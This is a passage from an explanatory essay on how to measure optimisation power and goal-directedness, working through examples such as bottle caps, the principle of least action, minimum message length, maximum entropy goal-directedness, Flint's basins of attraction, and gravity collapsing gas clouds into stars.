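Even an uncontroversial baseline may give a high score to something that few people would call an optimiser. Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), considers a lid screwed onto a bottle, which keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill. If an optimiser is anything whose presence makes a certain result much more likely, the lid is optimising for water in the bottle. Filan thinks the lid is just a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay there.

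In the follow-up *Draft*, Altair proposes **counterfactual optimisation** as a way to describe such cases precisely. For a chosen period of time, calculate how many bits the system gained by subtracting the score of its starting state from the score of its final state. Then calculate the average gain over a set of other starting conditions, and subtract that:

counterfactual optimisation = bits gained here − average bits gained from the other starting conditions

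Suppose a bottle can have any of eight water levels, treated as equally likely, and fuller is better. A full bottle scores three bits and an empty one scores zero. A capped bottle that stays full for a month gains nothing. Suppose that without the cap it would have ended the month empty, losing three bits. Compared with the world without the cap, the capped bottle's counterfactual optimisation is 0 − (−3), or three bits. If the comparison set contained equal numbers of capped and open bottles, all full at the start, the average loss would be 1.5 bits and the capped bottle would score only 1.5.

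The three bits are a fair measure of how much difference the cap makes, but not of whether it would keep working if its surroundings changed. A reader of the follow-up *Draft* commented that the cap's real failing is that it stops keeping the water in when its surroundings change. A reader of Filan made the same point by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would keep itself on the bottle whatever anyone did to remove it. This cap and the ordinary one would both score three bits on a shelf where nothing disturbed them. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on open problems, lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases and notes that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

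One could exclude the cap because "a rigid object of this shape" describes it more simply than any goal does. Filan therefore adds the example of his liver, which is too complicated to exclude this way. Without a liver he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance would be much lower. It still seems wrong to call the liver an optimiser of his bank balance.

Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a case where the measure errs in the other direction. He imagines playing Go well and trying hard to win, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side *more* likely to win. If Shin would win 99 games in 100, Filan's own victory scores about 0.01 bits, even though he is clearly optimising. A reader was less sure, because a player who cared only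 about his side winning ought to have let Shin play. But Filan doesn't know that Shin is there. A sensible baseline for measuring how well Filan plays would remove both players and put someone of ordinary ability in the seat.

### Reporting a baseline

One participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that every measure needs a baseline, and advised people to keep careful track of which one they were using. A score is much easier to interpret when people report it with answers to the following questions, which are listed here with possible answers for the heater.

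- What counts as an outcome, and what does that ignore? Sixteen bands of air temperature, one degree each. Nothing else about the room counts.
- What does the comparison remove? The heater and its thermostat, but not the tenant or the insulation.
- What takes its place? Nothing. A backup heater in the hall also stays off.
- Where does each trial start, and when does it end? The room is at 15°C at eight in the morning, and the reading is at noon.
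- Where do the probabilities come from? From 40 spring days with the heater off, 20 of which ended in the best band.
- What would the baseline score on its own? About 0.7 bits on average, if the other 15 bands are equally likely and the ranking has no ties. The heater's one bit is only slightly better.
- How much does the score change under another reasonable baseline? It rises to four bits if all 16 bands count equally.

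## Choosing the target without fitting it to the result

Anyone who picks the target after seeing the result can give any process the highest possible score. Among the eight equally likely states in the earlier table, the sixth best scored 0.42 bits. An observer who makes a new ranking with that state at the top can raise its score to three bits, the maximum for eight equally likely states. The maximum is higher when the outcomes are more detailed. A shuffled pack of 52 cards is in one of about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so a ranking that puts the actual order first gives the shuffle about 226 bits. If the outcomes form a continuous range, the exact result has a baseline probability of zero and the score is infinite.

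A better baseline doesn't help, because the problem is the ranking. Altair calls this problem a paradox in a *Draft* on detecting optimisation. His framework has to accept every ranking, since somebody could write a program to pursue any of them, but then anything counts as a strong optimiser for wherever it ended up. The reader who raised this objection on LessWrong in 2012 concluded that the score reflects the observer's choice of target more than it reflects the process.

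### The principle of least action

A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* found a harder case in physics. The **principle of least action** is a way of stating the laws of motion. For each path that an object could take between two points in a fixed time, physicists calculate a quantity called the action. They subtract the object's potential energy from its kinetic energy at each moment and add up the results over the whole journey. The object takes the path with the least action. (Strictly, tiny changes to the path must leave the action almost unchanged, which for short journeys means that it is a minimum.)

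Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it two seconds later at the same height. The ball rises about five metres, and its action is about −33 joule-seconds. The action would have been zero if the ball had stayed in the thrower's hand, or if it had followed a similar curve that reached ten metres in the same two seconds. If we rank the infinitely many possible paths by action, from lowest to highest, the real path comes first on every throw.

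The reader compared this to watching Kasparov. When several bodies move under one another's gravity, the reader could not work out their paths in advance, but the actual paths always had less action than any the reader could have suggested. Is the principle infinitely intelligent? The target here is a simple rule that holds for every throw. Nobody chose it to fit one particular throw, as an observer might with the shuffled cards, so a defence that works for the cards may still fail for the ball.

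### Charging for the target

Yudkowsky considers 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string, and asks how we know that a mind didn't want exactly that string. His answer comes from a version of Occam's razor called Minimum Message Length. To send someone a complete record of what a process did, you could list the results one by one, or you could first name a goal and say how reliably the process achieves it, which would let you describe the results more briefly. Naming the goal is worthwhile only if the whole message, including the goal, becomes shorter.

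Naming one particular string of 30 flips takes 30 bits. The receiver then knows the flips, which saves 30 bits, so nothing is gained. The other rows of the table cover a process that repeatedly brings about one of eight equally likely states, with a target that takes ten bits to name.

| Target and process | Cost of naming the target | Saving per observation | Observations | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
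| One particular string of 30 flips | 30 bits | 30 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| Always reaches the best state | 10 bits | 3 bits | 100 | 290 bits |
| Reaches the best state 90% of the time | 10 bits | 2.25 bits | 100 | 215 bits |
| Reaches the best state, seen once | 10 bits | 3 bits | 1 | −7 bits |

The less reliable process saves less because the sender still has to report which runs failed and what happened in them. (Stating the 90% figure would take a few more bits.) The last row fits Yudkowsky's remark in the comments that, for a single problem, stating the goal may be hardly any shorter than stating the output. He describes the test as a kind of accounting. An observer uses some of the evidence to suppose that there is an optimiser, some to infer its target and some to infer its power. If the inferred optimiser then explains or predicts the remaining evidence well enough to make up for the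 evidence used, the observer has made an "epistemic profit".

Altair reaches a similar result using Bayes' rule. Suppose that one coin in 10,000 always lands heads. A fair coin gives 20 heads in a row only once in 1,048,576 attempts, so the odds after seeing this are about 105 to 1 that the coin is a trick coin. Now suppose the 20 flips look random. We can imagine a trick coin for each of the 1,048,576 possible strings, including this one. If these coins split the one-in-10,000 chance equally, the matching coin's low prior probability cancels out the advantage of predicting the flips perfectly. The odds remain about 10,000 to 1 in favour of a fair coin.

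The shuffled cards fail the message-length test for the same reason, because naming their order takes 226 bits and saves only 226. But the number of bits needed to name a target depends on the language. Altair would use **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. This would detect patterns that people miss, such as flips that spell out the binary digits of pi. However, no program can calculate it in general, and it depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that this amount can be arbitrarily large. Enough data can make up for the extra length. If a language needed 1,010 bits to name the target in the table, the reliable process would still save at least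 that many bits after 337 observations. With only a few observations, the result can depend on the choice of language.

The idea is also harder to apply to physical systems than to strings. Altair began work on physical systems in *draft inferring minimizers*, but stopped after distinguishing rankings that have a lowest element from those that don't.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show that a short description may not identify what an agent wants. They explain behaviour with a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. A chess player who wins every game might want to win and plan well, or want to lose and plan exactly backwards. These explanations are about equally simple and predict the same move in every position, so watching more games cannot show which is right. Another simple explanation is that the player wants to do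 whatever they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, for humans, such empty explanations are shorter than any reasonable account of our goals and biases.

This is a serious problem for a machine that has to learn what people want, but it matters less for measuring optimisation power, which requires only a ranking on which the outcomes reliably place high. The chess player's games end in wins, at the top of the ranking from loss to win, whatever the player secretly hoped for.

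### Looking for a better mechanical description

Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description that avoids talk of optimisation. Without this condition, the coin that always lands heads would pass the message-length test, because "it wants heads" is short and saves one bit on every flip. He thinks explaining a system by its goal works better than explaining it mechanically when disturbances make its steps too hard to predict but leave a narrow final outcome predictable.

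This condition rules out the thrown ball. Newton's laws already give its whole path, and the principle of least action gives the same one. The principle also takes the end of the path as given, whereas for the friend's drive to the airport, the end is what we could predict. If somebody bats the ball sideways in mid-air, it takes the path of least action to its new endpoint instead of finding another way to the thrower's hand.

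Yudkowsky stresses that the condition depends on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind could model human brains as moving parts and would not need to think of us as having goals. But understanding how something works doesn't stop it from being an optimiser. A reader of his essay had argued that climbing a single hill takes a less powerful optimiser than finding the highest of many peaks, even if both end points are equally improbable. Yudkowsky objected that, by this reasoning, playing draughts seemed to take no optimisation power, because a program had recently solved the game and could play it as deterministically as water runs downhill. He later made clear that he considered the program the most powerful optimiser possible for that game. This fits the score, which compares the result with a baseline and doesn't change when someone works out the mechanism. The condition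 is therefore more useful for deciding when to talk about goals than for deciding whether optimisation is taking place.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the condition into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which tries to maximise some function. The observer starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half, and then updates:

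probability of an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Here *G* is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions taken together, and *D* is its probability under the device descriptions. In both groups, simpler descriptions can carry more weight.

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola, so Newtonian physics does better. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

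They also tried the calculation on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. If the triangle were an agent, it would head for one of the balloons. If it were a device, its next move would depend on its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The calculation classed some paths as an agent's and others as a device's.

The answer depends on how the observer weights the descriptions. If a device can be any program, one of those programs can contain a general-purpose planner, so an agent description can beat the best device description by at most the length of that planner. The observer can avoid this by penalising slow programs, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't apply to the planning in agent descriptions. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the length penalty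 on goals, but the observer can't derive that figure from the system's behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether algorithms of this kind can separate agents from other systems even in principle, since the same system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

### Watching the process in many systems

One participant in the 2012 discussion proposed choosing the target by experiment. An observer watches the process change one system and lists every goal that the new state serves better than the old one. The observer then watches the process act on other systems and crosses off any goal that it fails to serve. Once only a narrow target remains, the observer predicts that the process will move a new system toward that target. The participant thought that an observer who can predict this confidently, without knowing how the process works, has excellent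 grounds for calling it an optimisation process for that target.

For example, a climate-control unit might take a damp room from 15°C to 20°C. The air is now warmer, drier and closer to 20°C, so all three are possible goals. In a second room the unit cools the air from 28°C to 20°C, which rules out "warmer". In a third, very dry room, the air becomes more humid, which rules out "drier". If the goal is the remaining one, 20°C, the unit should cool a room at 24°C by four degrees.

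The prediction matters because some goals will survive by luck. If an observer starts with 1,024 possible goals, and each has an even chance of being served by accident in any one system, about one will survive a test on ten systems. A goal that survived by luck has only a one in 1,024 chance of also passing ten new tests.

The procedure removes targets that someone has fitted to a single result. It doesn't remove the principle of least action, which every thrown ball obeys, so the observer still needs to ask whether a mechanical description works just as well. The observer also has to decide which systems to try and what counts as the same goal in each. "Closer to 20°C" is easy to define in both a bedroom and a greenhouse, but it is harder to say which result in chess corresponds to a profit in business.

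Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test on the language model GPT-OSS-20B, which had to move through mazes to a goal square. When the researchers rotated or mirrored the mazes, or swapped the start with the goal, the model's performance did not change significantly, as we would expect if it was heading for the goal square rather than for one corner of the grid. They then added a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. The goal square alone doesn't explain these moves, and mazes without keys would not have revealed the model's attraction to them.

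Arghal and colleagues note that experiments like these can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. For instance, the agent must pursue its goal perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, which is unlikely for language models. In a LessWrong reply to *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a commenter proposes a looser rule, much like Flint's criterion but allowing for degrees, and calls the exact definition an open research question.

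### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed a formal measure called **maximum entropy goal-directedness** (MEG) from an idea similar to the message-length test. They call a system goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it maximises that function.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. The proposed utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. There are three steps in the calculation:

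1. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This models a mouse with that goal and that level of success, while assuming as little else as possible.
2. Choose the model that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual decisions, and subtract the figure for random guessing.

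For a system that makes several decisions, the formula adds up the results:

MEG = maximum over models of the average of Σ [log *p*(decision) − log(1 / number of options)]

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the decision, and the average is over what the system actually does. For the mouse, the models make the probability of each move proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents how closely the mouse follows the goal. When β is zero, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it moves toward the cheese more reliably.

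For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model has β = log 2 and also gives the cheese an 80% chance. The model's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19. These figures use natural logarithms, so they are in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit.

The table compares MEG with Yudkowsky's score, using a baseline in which the mouse has an even chance of getting the cheese.

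| How often the mouse gets the cheese | Average score in bits | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 |
| 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | 1 |

A mouse that moves at random does not get a higher MEG score when it finds the cheese by luck. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because both are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the result negative when a system does worse than chance, but they use the simpler version in their paper. MEG stays the same if every utility is doubled, and it is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect.

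When the utility function is unknown, the observer chooses a class of possible functions, calculates MEG for each and keeps the highest result. If utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are really just three possibilities: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese or is indifferent.

The calculation picks the target that best fits the behaviour, so it may seem to repeat the original mistake. MacDermott and colleagues limit the problem by letting the observer decide which variables the utility function can depend on, and by leaving out the system's own actions. If actions were included, anything that behaved predictably could get the maximum score for the goal of doing what it does. For this reason, they say, measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very informative. They mention that one could instead penalise complicated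 utility functions, which MEG does not do. That would be closer to Yudkowsky's test.

One of their experiments shows that the best-fitting target can differ from the real one. In a grid called CliffWorld, an agent tries to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while gusts of wind push it toward the edge. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured agents that behaved optimally for each version. MEG for the real goal fell as the goal grew, because more ways of behaving would have done well. But when the researchers used whichever utility function best fitted the behaviour, MEG stayed high. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares explained their behaviour better than the goal they had been given.

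### What MEG leaves out

An observer who leaves out the variable that a system actually optimises may get a misleadingly low result. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that two almost identical agents can have very different MEG if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. They therefore treat MEG as a measure of how much evidence a set of variables provides for goal-directedness, so a low figure doesn't prove that a system has no goal.

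This answers part of the criticism in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, which uses the example of a mouse searching a grid that contains no cheese. MEG is zero however the mouse moves, so a determined search scores the same as wandering. That is fair if MEG measures evidence, because nothing the mouse does in that grid could show that it wants cheese.

A harder objection concerns how precisely to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or something to stop it feeling hungry, and all three goals would lead it to move the same way. Offering it bread could separate some of these goals, but there would always be finer distinctions left to test. The paper concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. Once the observer has stated the model, its fit can still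 be a fact about the system, as can a score relative to a stated baseline.

If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, any behaviour maximises it, so anything can count as an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) therefore calls something a non-trivial agent only if its way of choosing changes in response to some change in its circumstances. This excludes a coin that always lands heads but could include a thermostat.

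Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, raise a different problem. Everitt had helped to develop MEG, but this later paper argues that such measures confuse having a goal with being able to achieve it. A clumsy system may be trying as hard as it can. Their alternative compares a system's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

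goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its abilities − random performance)

In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using slightly inaccurate measurements. The researchers separately test how well the model can estimate a block's height, and use the results to simulate how tall its towers would be if it made full use of that ability. If random pairs of blocks averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's actual towers 16 cm, its goal-directedness would be 0.5. The models they tested in early 2025 often took fewer measurements when building a tower than when they only had to estimate a height.

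This method still requires someone to judge which abilities a task needs, but it largely avoids choosing a target after the fact, because the researchers tell the model what to do before it starts. They can't give gravity instructions, so its target has to come from the other tests.

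## Scoring gravity

In 2012, a LessWrong reader called gravity a weak optimiser. The reader saw that gravity pulls masses together and inferred that its target was small distances between them. But many masses stay apart, because gravity has very few ways of rearranging its surroundings to bring them closer.

Small distances are a fair target because gravity can fail to produce them. Anyone can state the target in advance, let go of something new and see whether it ends up closer to the ground. The person who had asked for a definition replied that gravity is superb at moving masses in straight lines through curved spacetime, to show how easily one can fit a target to the result.

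The conclusion that gravity is a weak optimiser is less secure than the choice of target, because it is based on gravity's failures and not on a calculation in bits. A process can miss the best outcome every time and still score highly, as the Corolla's designers did. The limited ways gravity can move masses explain why some stay apart, but we would still need to calculate how improbable it is that the others are together.

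Failures are also easier to notice than successes. A boulder halfway up a hill looks like something that gravity has failed to bring down, but it is easy to overlook that gravity also pulled together the planet under the hill.

### Hollows and ridges

Nobody in the 2012 discussion calculated a score, so this section applies Yudkowsky's formula to an invented example. A patch of rough ground has 1,024 cells, ranked by height, with the lowest cell best. In the baseline, a ball is equally likely to land on any cell and sticks where it lands.

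Under gravity, the ball rolls downhill and stops in a hollow. If 64 of the 1,024 cells are as low as that hollow or lower, a ball fixed in a random cell would do as well one time in sixteen, so gravity scores four bits. An agent that carries the ball over the ridges to the lowest cell scores ten bits.

A different starting point might have led to a different hollow. Suppose the ground has four of them.

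| Hollow's place in the ranking | Share of the ground that drains into it | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (the lowest cell) | 1/8 | 10 |
| 16th | 1/4 | 6 |
| 64th | 1/2 | 4 |
| 256th | 1/8 | 2 |

A ball that lands at random and then rolls averages five bits. One that sticks where it lands averages 1.44 bits, the usual score for a blind pick. Gravity therefore does clearly better than chance, but worse than the agent, which scores ten bits. A blind pick has one chance in 32 of scoring at least five bits and one in 1,024 of scoring at least ten, so the agent's score is 32 times less likely to arise by chance.

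The size of the gap depends on the ground. In a smooth bowl, every ball reaches the lowest cell, and gravity scores the same ten bits as the agent. On ground so jagged that a ball can only reach the lowest of four neighbouring cells with random heights, gravity averages about three bits, while the agent still scores ten. The reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* who contrasted climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many peaks suggested comparing optimisers this way, by their average score over a class of landscapes.

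Gravity also reduces the agent's score by sometimes producing the same result. If the baseline is a ball that rolls freely instead of sticking, it reaches the lowest cell one time in eight without the agent, so the agent scores only three bits for putting it there.

Another participant in the 2012 discussion wondered why water's target had to be the lowest possible place and couldn't be any local low point. On the invented ground, this target ranks the four hollows equal first, above the other 1,020 cells. A rolling ball always reaches one of the four and scores eight bits, the maximum for this target. The agent that carries the ball to the lowest cell also scores eight. The target isn't fitted to one particular result, because it applies to any ground and an observer can state it before the ball lands. So gravity is as powerful as the agent at getting a ball into some hollow, but much less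 powerful at getting it into the deepest one.

### Orbits, sandpiles and dams

Gravity often doesn't bring objects all the way together. The Moon has circled the Earth for more than four billion years without falling into it. Gravity constantly bends the Moon's path toward the Earth, but the Moon moves sideways fast enough to keep missing, and almost nothing in space slows it down. The tides that the Moon raises on the Earth are even driving it away, by about four centimetres a year.

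Dry sand poured onto a table forms a cone with sides at roughly 30 to 35 degrees. Most of the grains would be closer to the centre of the Earth if the heap were flat, but friction holds them on the slope.

Water behind a dam would be lower on the other side of the wall, but it would first have to rise to the top, and gravity doesn't lift it. If somebody fills a hose with water and lays it over a wall that isn't too high, gravity will drain the reservoir through the hose, including the stretch that runs uphill. This illustrates what the 2012 reader meant by limited means, since gravity can supply the force but can't put the hose in place.

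Friction keeps the sand up, but it also lets a ball come to rest at the bottom of a valley. Without friction, the ball would roll up the far side to its starting height, roll back and never stop, because gravity slows the ball on the way up as much as it speeds it up on the way down. The ball can settle only when something turns its motion into heat, and the Moon stays up partly because it loses so little energy to friction. The four bits for the ball in the hollow therefore belong to gravity and friction together, just as Yudkowsky credited a power plant to an economy as well as to its engineers.

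### A collapsing cloud

Clouds of gas in space also have to lose energy before they can settle, and when they do, gravity's score is enormous. Suppose gravity gathers a cloud of 10⁵⁷ particles, about as many as the Sun contains, into a thousandth of its original volume. Like the score for the rough ground, the one below is a new calculation using Yudkowsky's formula, not a figure from the 2012 discussion.

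The ranking goes by the smallest sphere around the cloud's centre that contains every particle, and a smaller sphere is better. The baseline scatters each particle independently through the original volume. (Without gravity, a real gas would spread out further still, so this baseline is kind to chance.) One particle has a chance of one in 1,000 of being in the smaller sphere, which is worth about ten bits. The particles are independent, so their bits add up:

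score = 10⁵⁷ × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10⁵⁸ bits

Each particle contributes about as much as the agent scored for finding the lowest of 1,024 cells.

This is the same kind of target that the 2012 reader used, small distances between masses, and gravity is strong on this target. Yet the cloud still falls short of the top of the ranking, because a black hole would be far more compact. A typical star takes about ten million years to contract, according to the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2009) in *Gravity, entropy, and cosmology*. It then shines for about ten billion years without changing much in size, because nuclear fusion replaces the energy it radiates. Someone who counted failures would therefore have to include every shining star.

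Gravity's total is so large mainly because the cloud contains so many particles. When a compressor fills a 12-litre diving cylinder to 200 times atmospheric pressure, it squeezes the air into 1/200 of its former volume, which is worth 7.6 bits per molecule. The cylinder holds about 6 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the compressor scores about 5 × 10²⁶ bits. Gravity's total is about 10³¹ times higher, but its score per particle is only 10 bits, compared with 7.6 for the compressor. Total bits are therefore a poor way to compare processes that work on very different amounts of matter.

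Gravity doesn't collapse every cloud. If the gas is so hot that its particles move faster on average than escape velocity, the cloud expands. Even a cloud that starts at absolute zero won't shrink far unless it can lose heat. In Wallace's simplified model, where the gas stays evenly spread, a cloud that can't lose heat contracts from absolute zero to half its original radius and stops. This reduces its volume to an eighth, which scores three bits per particle instead of ten.

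In a dense cluster of old stars, gravity makes the core contract and the outskirts expand because, as Wallace explains, the core passes energy to the outskirts. The cluster is getting worse if it is ranked by the smallest sphere that contains every star, but better if it is ranked by the sphere that contains the innermost 1%.

### Where the heat goes

The cloud seems to become much more orderly as it shrinks so, as with Yudkowsky's switch, something else must become less orderly.

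Part of the answer is in the gas. The mathematical physicist John Baez (2000), in *Can Gravity Decrease Entropy?*, considers a cloud whose inward pull and internal motion are in balance. As it shrinks, we know more about where each particle is but less about how it is moving, because the gas heats up. The number of possible positions falls with the cube of the radius. The range of possible momenta grows too, but only as the radius to the power of −3/2. For a cloud that shrinks to a tenth of its radius, and so to a thousandth of its volume:

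- The range of positions becomes 1,000 times smaller, a loss of about ten bits per particle.
- The range of momenta becomes about 32 times larger, a gain of about five bits per particle.

The entropy of the gas therefore falls by about five bits per particle, half the fall calculated from the particles' positions alone. The score is still ten bits per particle, because the ranking doesn't depend on how fast the particles move. The score is thus twice the fall in entropy, whereas in Yudkowsky's example of the switch both were one bit.

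When the gas in the cloud falls inward, half of the energy released heats the gas, and the other half has to leave the cloud. Baez hints that the missing entropy goes with it, but leaves readers to work out where. Wallace explains that the cloud radiates its heat as light and other electromagnetic waves, and their entropy rises by more than the entropy of the gas falls. He imagines two or three Suns' worth of iron in a box a hundred light years across. By the time the iron has shrunk to a cold neutron star, the radiation in the box has, by his very rough estimate, 10¹⁶ times as much entropy as the star.

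Wallace corrects a common belief that gravity makes clumped matter more disordered than scattered matter. If the belief were true, the cloud's collapse would not make the gas itself more orderly. Wallace estimates that ordinary matter in today's stars has about 36 bits less entropy per proton or neutron than it had in the hot gas of the early universe. Black holes are the exception, since a black hole has far more entropy than the star that collapsed to form it. For a black hole, a higher score no longer means more order, because the most compact outcome is also the most disordered.

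Gravity scores close to zero if the baseline includes the radiation and treats every microscopic arrangement of gas and radiation with the same total energy as equally likely. Compact matter surrounded by escaped heat can exist in vastly more arrangements than a scattered cloud can, so a compact result is roughly what we should expect. This is Yudkowsky's photon example on a cosmic scale. The compact result is improbable only to someone who cares where the matter is and ignores the details of the light.

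### One star or 10⁵⁷ particles

Coarse-graining can remove nearly all of the score's roughly 10⁵⁸ bits in another way. An astronomer might only want to know whether a certain region contains a star, which leaves two possible outcomes. If both are equally likely in the baseline, a star scores one bit. If the baseline comes from a survey in which one region in a thousand had a star, a star scores about ten bits.

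Grouping the outcomes does not by itself make the score collapse. Suppose "star" means that all the particles are inside the smaller sphere, and the astronomer calculates its probability by assuming the particles are scattered independently. There are still only two outcomes, but the probability of a star is as tiny as before, so the score is unchanged. The score collapses because an astronomer who no longer thinks about particles has to get the probability from somewhere else. A survey of the sky is a poor source, because the stars in it formed under gravity. The passenger in Demski's example makes the same mistake when he estimates where the car would go without his friend while assuming that his friend is driving.

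It can still be right to count many parts as one object. Suppose a porter carries a sack of a million grains of sand to the lowest of the 1,024 cells. The porter scores ten bits if the sack counts as one object, and ten million bits if each grain counts separately. Ten bits is fairer because the sack would have held the grains together without the porter. Nothing would have held the gas together without gravity, so gravity's larger score better measures how much difference it made to the cloud's particles. The one-bit score measures how surprised the astronomer should be to find a star after thinking the chances were even.

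### How well the result survives disturbance

None of these scores reflects what would have happened if someone had interfered, which is the main test for optimising systems in Flint's *The ground of optimization*. The **basin of attraction** is Flint's term for the set of starting states from which such a system reaches its target. The system includes everything involved, so Flint does not need to separate the optimiser from what it acts on. For a ball in a valley, the basin of attraction is every position in the valley, and the target is the bottom.

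Flint measures **robustness** by how many features of the system can change, and by how much, without stopping it from reaching its target. The ball is robust to changes in its position and speed but not in its shape, since a cube wouldn't roll.

The table below uses the invented ground to show how robustness differs from the score. The ball starts on the 800th-lowest cell, on a slope that leads to the hollow ranked 64th. In the last column, a robot like the one in Flint's example tries to move the ball to the lowest cell.

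| Disturbance | Ball alone (bits) | Ball with robot (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 |
| A shove back up the slope | 4 | 10 |
| A barrier at the 512th-lowest cell | 1 | 10 |
| A cube in place of the ball, which stays where it is | 0.36 | 10 |
| Damage that stops the robot working | 4 | 4 |
| A change to the robot's code that reverses its goal | 4 | 0 |

The last two rows show the robot's disadvantage, which is that it is more fragile. Flint points out that very few microscopic changes would stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley, but many would break a computer or change its goal. Even so, a working robot can overcome many obstacles that gravity can't, and this is the clearest sense in which gravity is weak. It is true even in a smooth bowl, where gravity and the robot score ten bits each as long as nobody interferes.

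A process can score high without being robust. A good billiards player can set up a trick shot that sends six balls into six pockets, which would be extraordinarily unlikely by chance. But the trick fails if someone nudges a ball while they are moving. Flint uses moving billiard balls as an example of something that isn't an optimising system, because any such nudge changes where they come to rest.

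The collapsing cloud is robust to small disturbances. If a passing star stirs the gas gently, the cloud will probably still collapse, but if something heats the gas enough for its particles to escape, the cloud will disperse. Its basin of attraction has an edge, as the valley's does, and the figure of 10⁵⁸ bits doesn't measure how close the cloud is to that edge.

A satellite in orbit fails Flint's test because, if something pushes it, it follows a new orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one. Later in the essay, Flint uses a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a repeating loop that a system settles into, which would make the orbit a target. The earlier description is correct, because an ordinary orbit doesn't draw nearby paths back to itself as a limit cycle does.

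A comment on the essay complicates the example. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere eventually brings down a low satellite, so the satellite behaves like a ball in a valley if the target is burnt wreckage on the Earth's surface. With thrusters that correct its course, it becomes an optimising system for its orbit. The air helps the first system reach its target but disturbs the second. An observer has to decide what is inside the system before testing how robust it is, as with the boundary of a baseline.

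The comment also questions how Flint chooses the basin of attraction. Flint excludes the bottle cap because its basin is no larger than its target. Both contain only the arrangements with all the water inside the bottle, and a molecule that gets out doesn't tend to return. But the basin could equally include arrangements with molecules anywhere in a sealed room. Water outside a bottle with an ordinary cap would stay there, but if the cap let molecules in and not out, all the water would end up in the bottle and the system would pass the test. The commenter suggests requiring a basin larger than the target, then checking whether the system moves from that basin to the target. This seems an improvement, because it doesn't let the observer settle the answer by definition.

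In a review of *The ground of optimization*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the definition's words about disturbances are redundant. If a shove leaves the ball in the valley, the ball is at another starting point in the basin, and the definition already requires it to reach the bottom from there. This is correct if "starting point" covers the whole system, including any barrier across the valley. A ball alone can't get past the barrier to the bottom, but a ball with a robot can, so that starting point is only in the second system's basin. Robustness is, in effect, the size of the basin, while the score in bits depends on the size of the target relative to a baseline that someone has to choose.

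Flint does consider the size of the target in one case, the second law of thermodynamics. The universe moves toward maximum disorder from almost any starting point, but Flint calls this an extremely weak optimising system at most, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to maximum disorder, so the target is almost as large as the basin. The same commenter objected that a system which gets nearly everything into its target should count as strong. That would be true if strength meant reliability, but the score in bits depends on the size of the target. A process that always hits a target covering 99% of the possibilities scores about 0.01 bits, which is consistent with Flint's view.

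### Whether a rolling ball optimises at all

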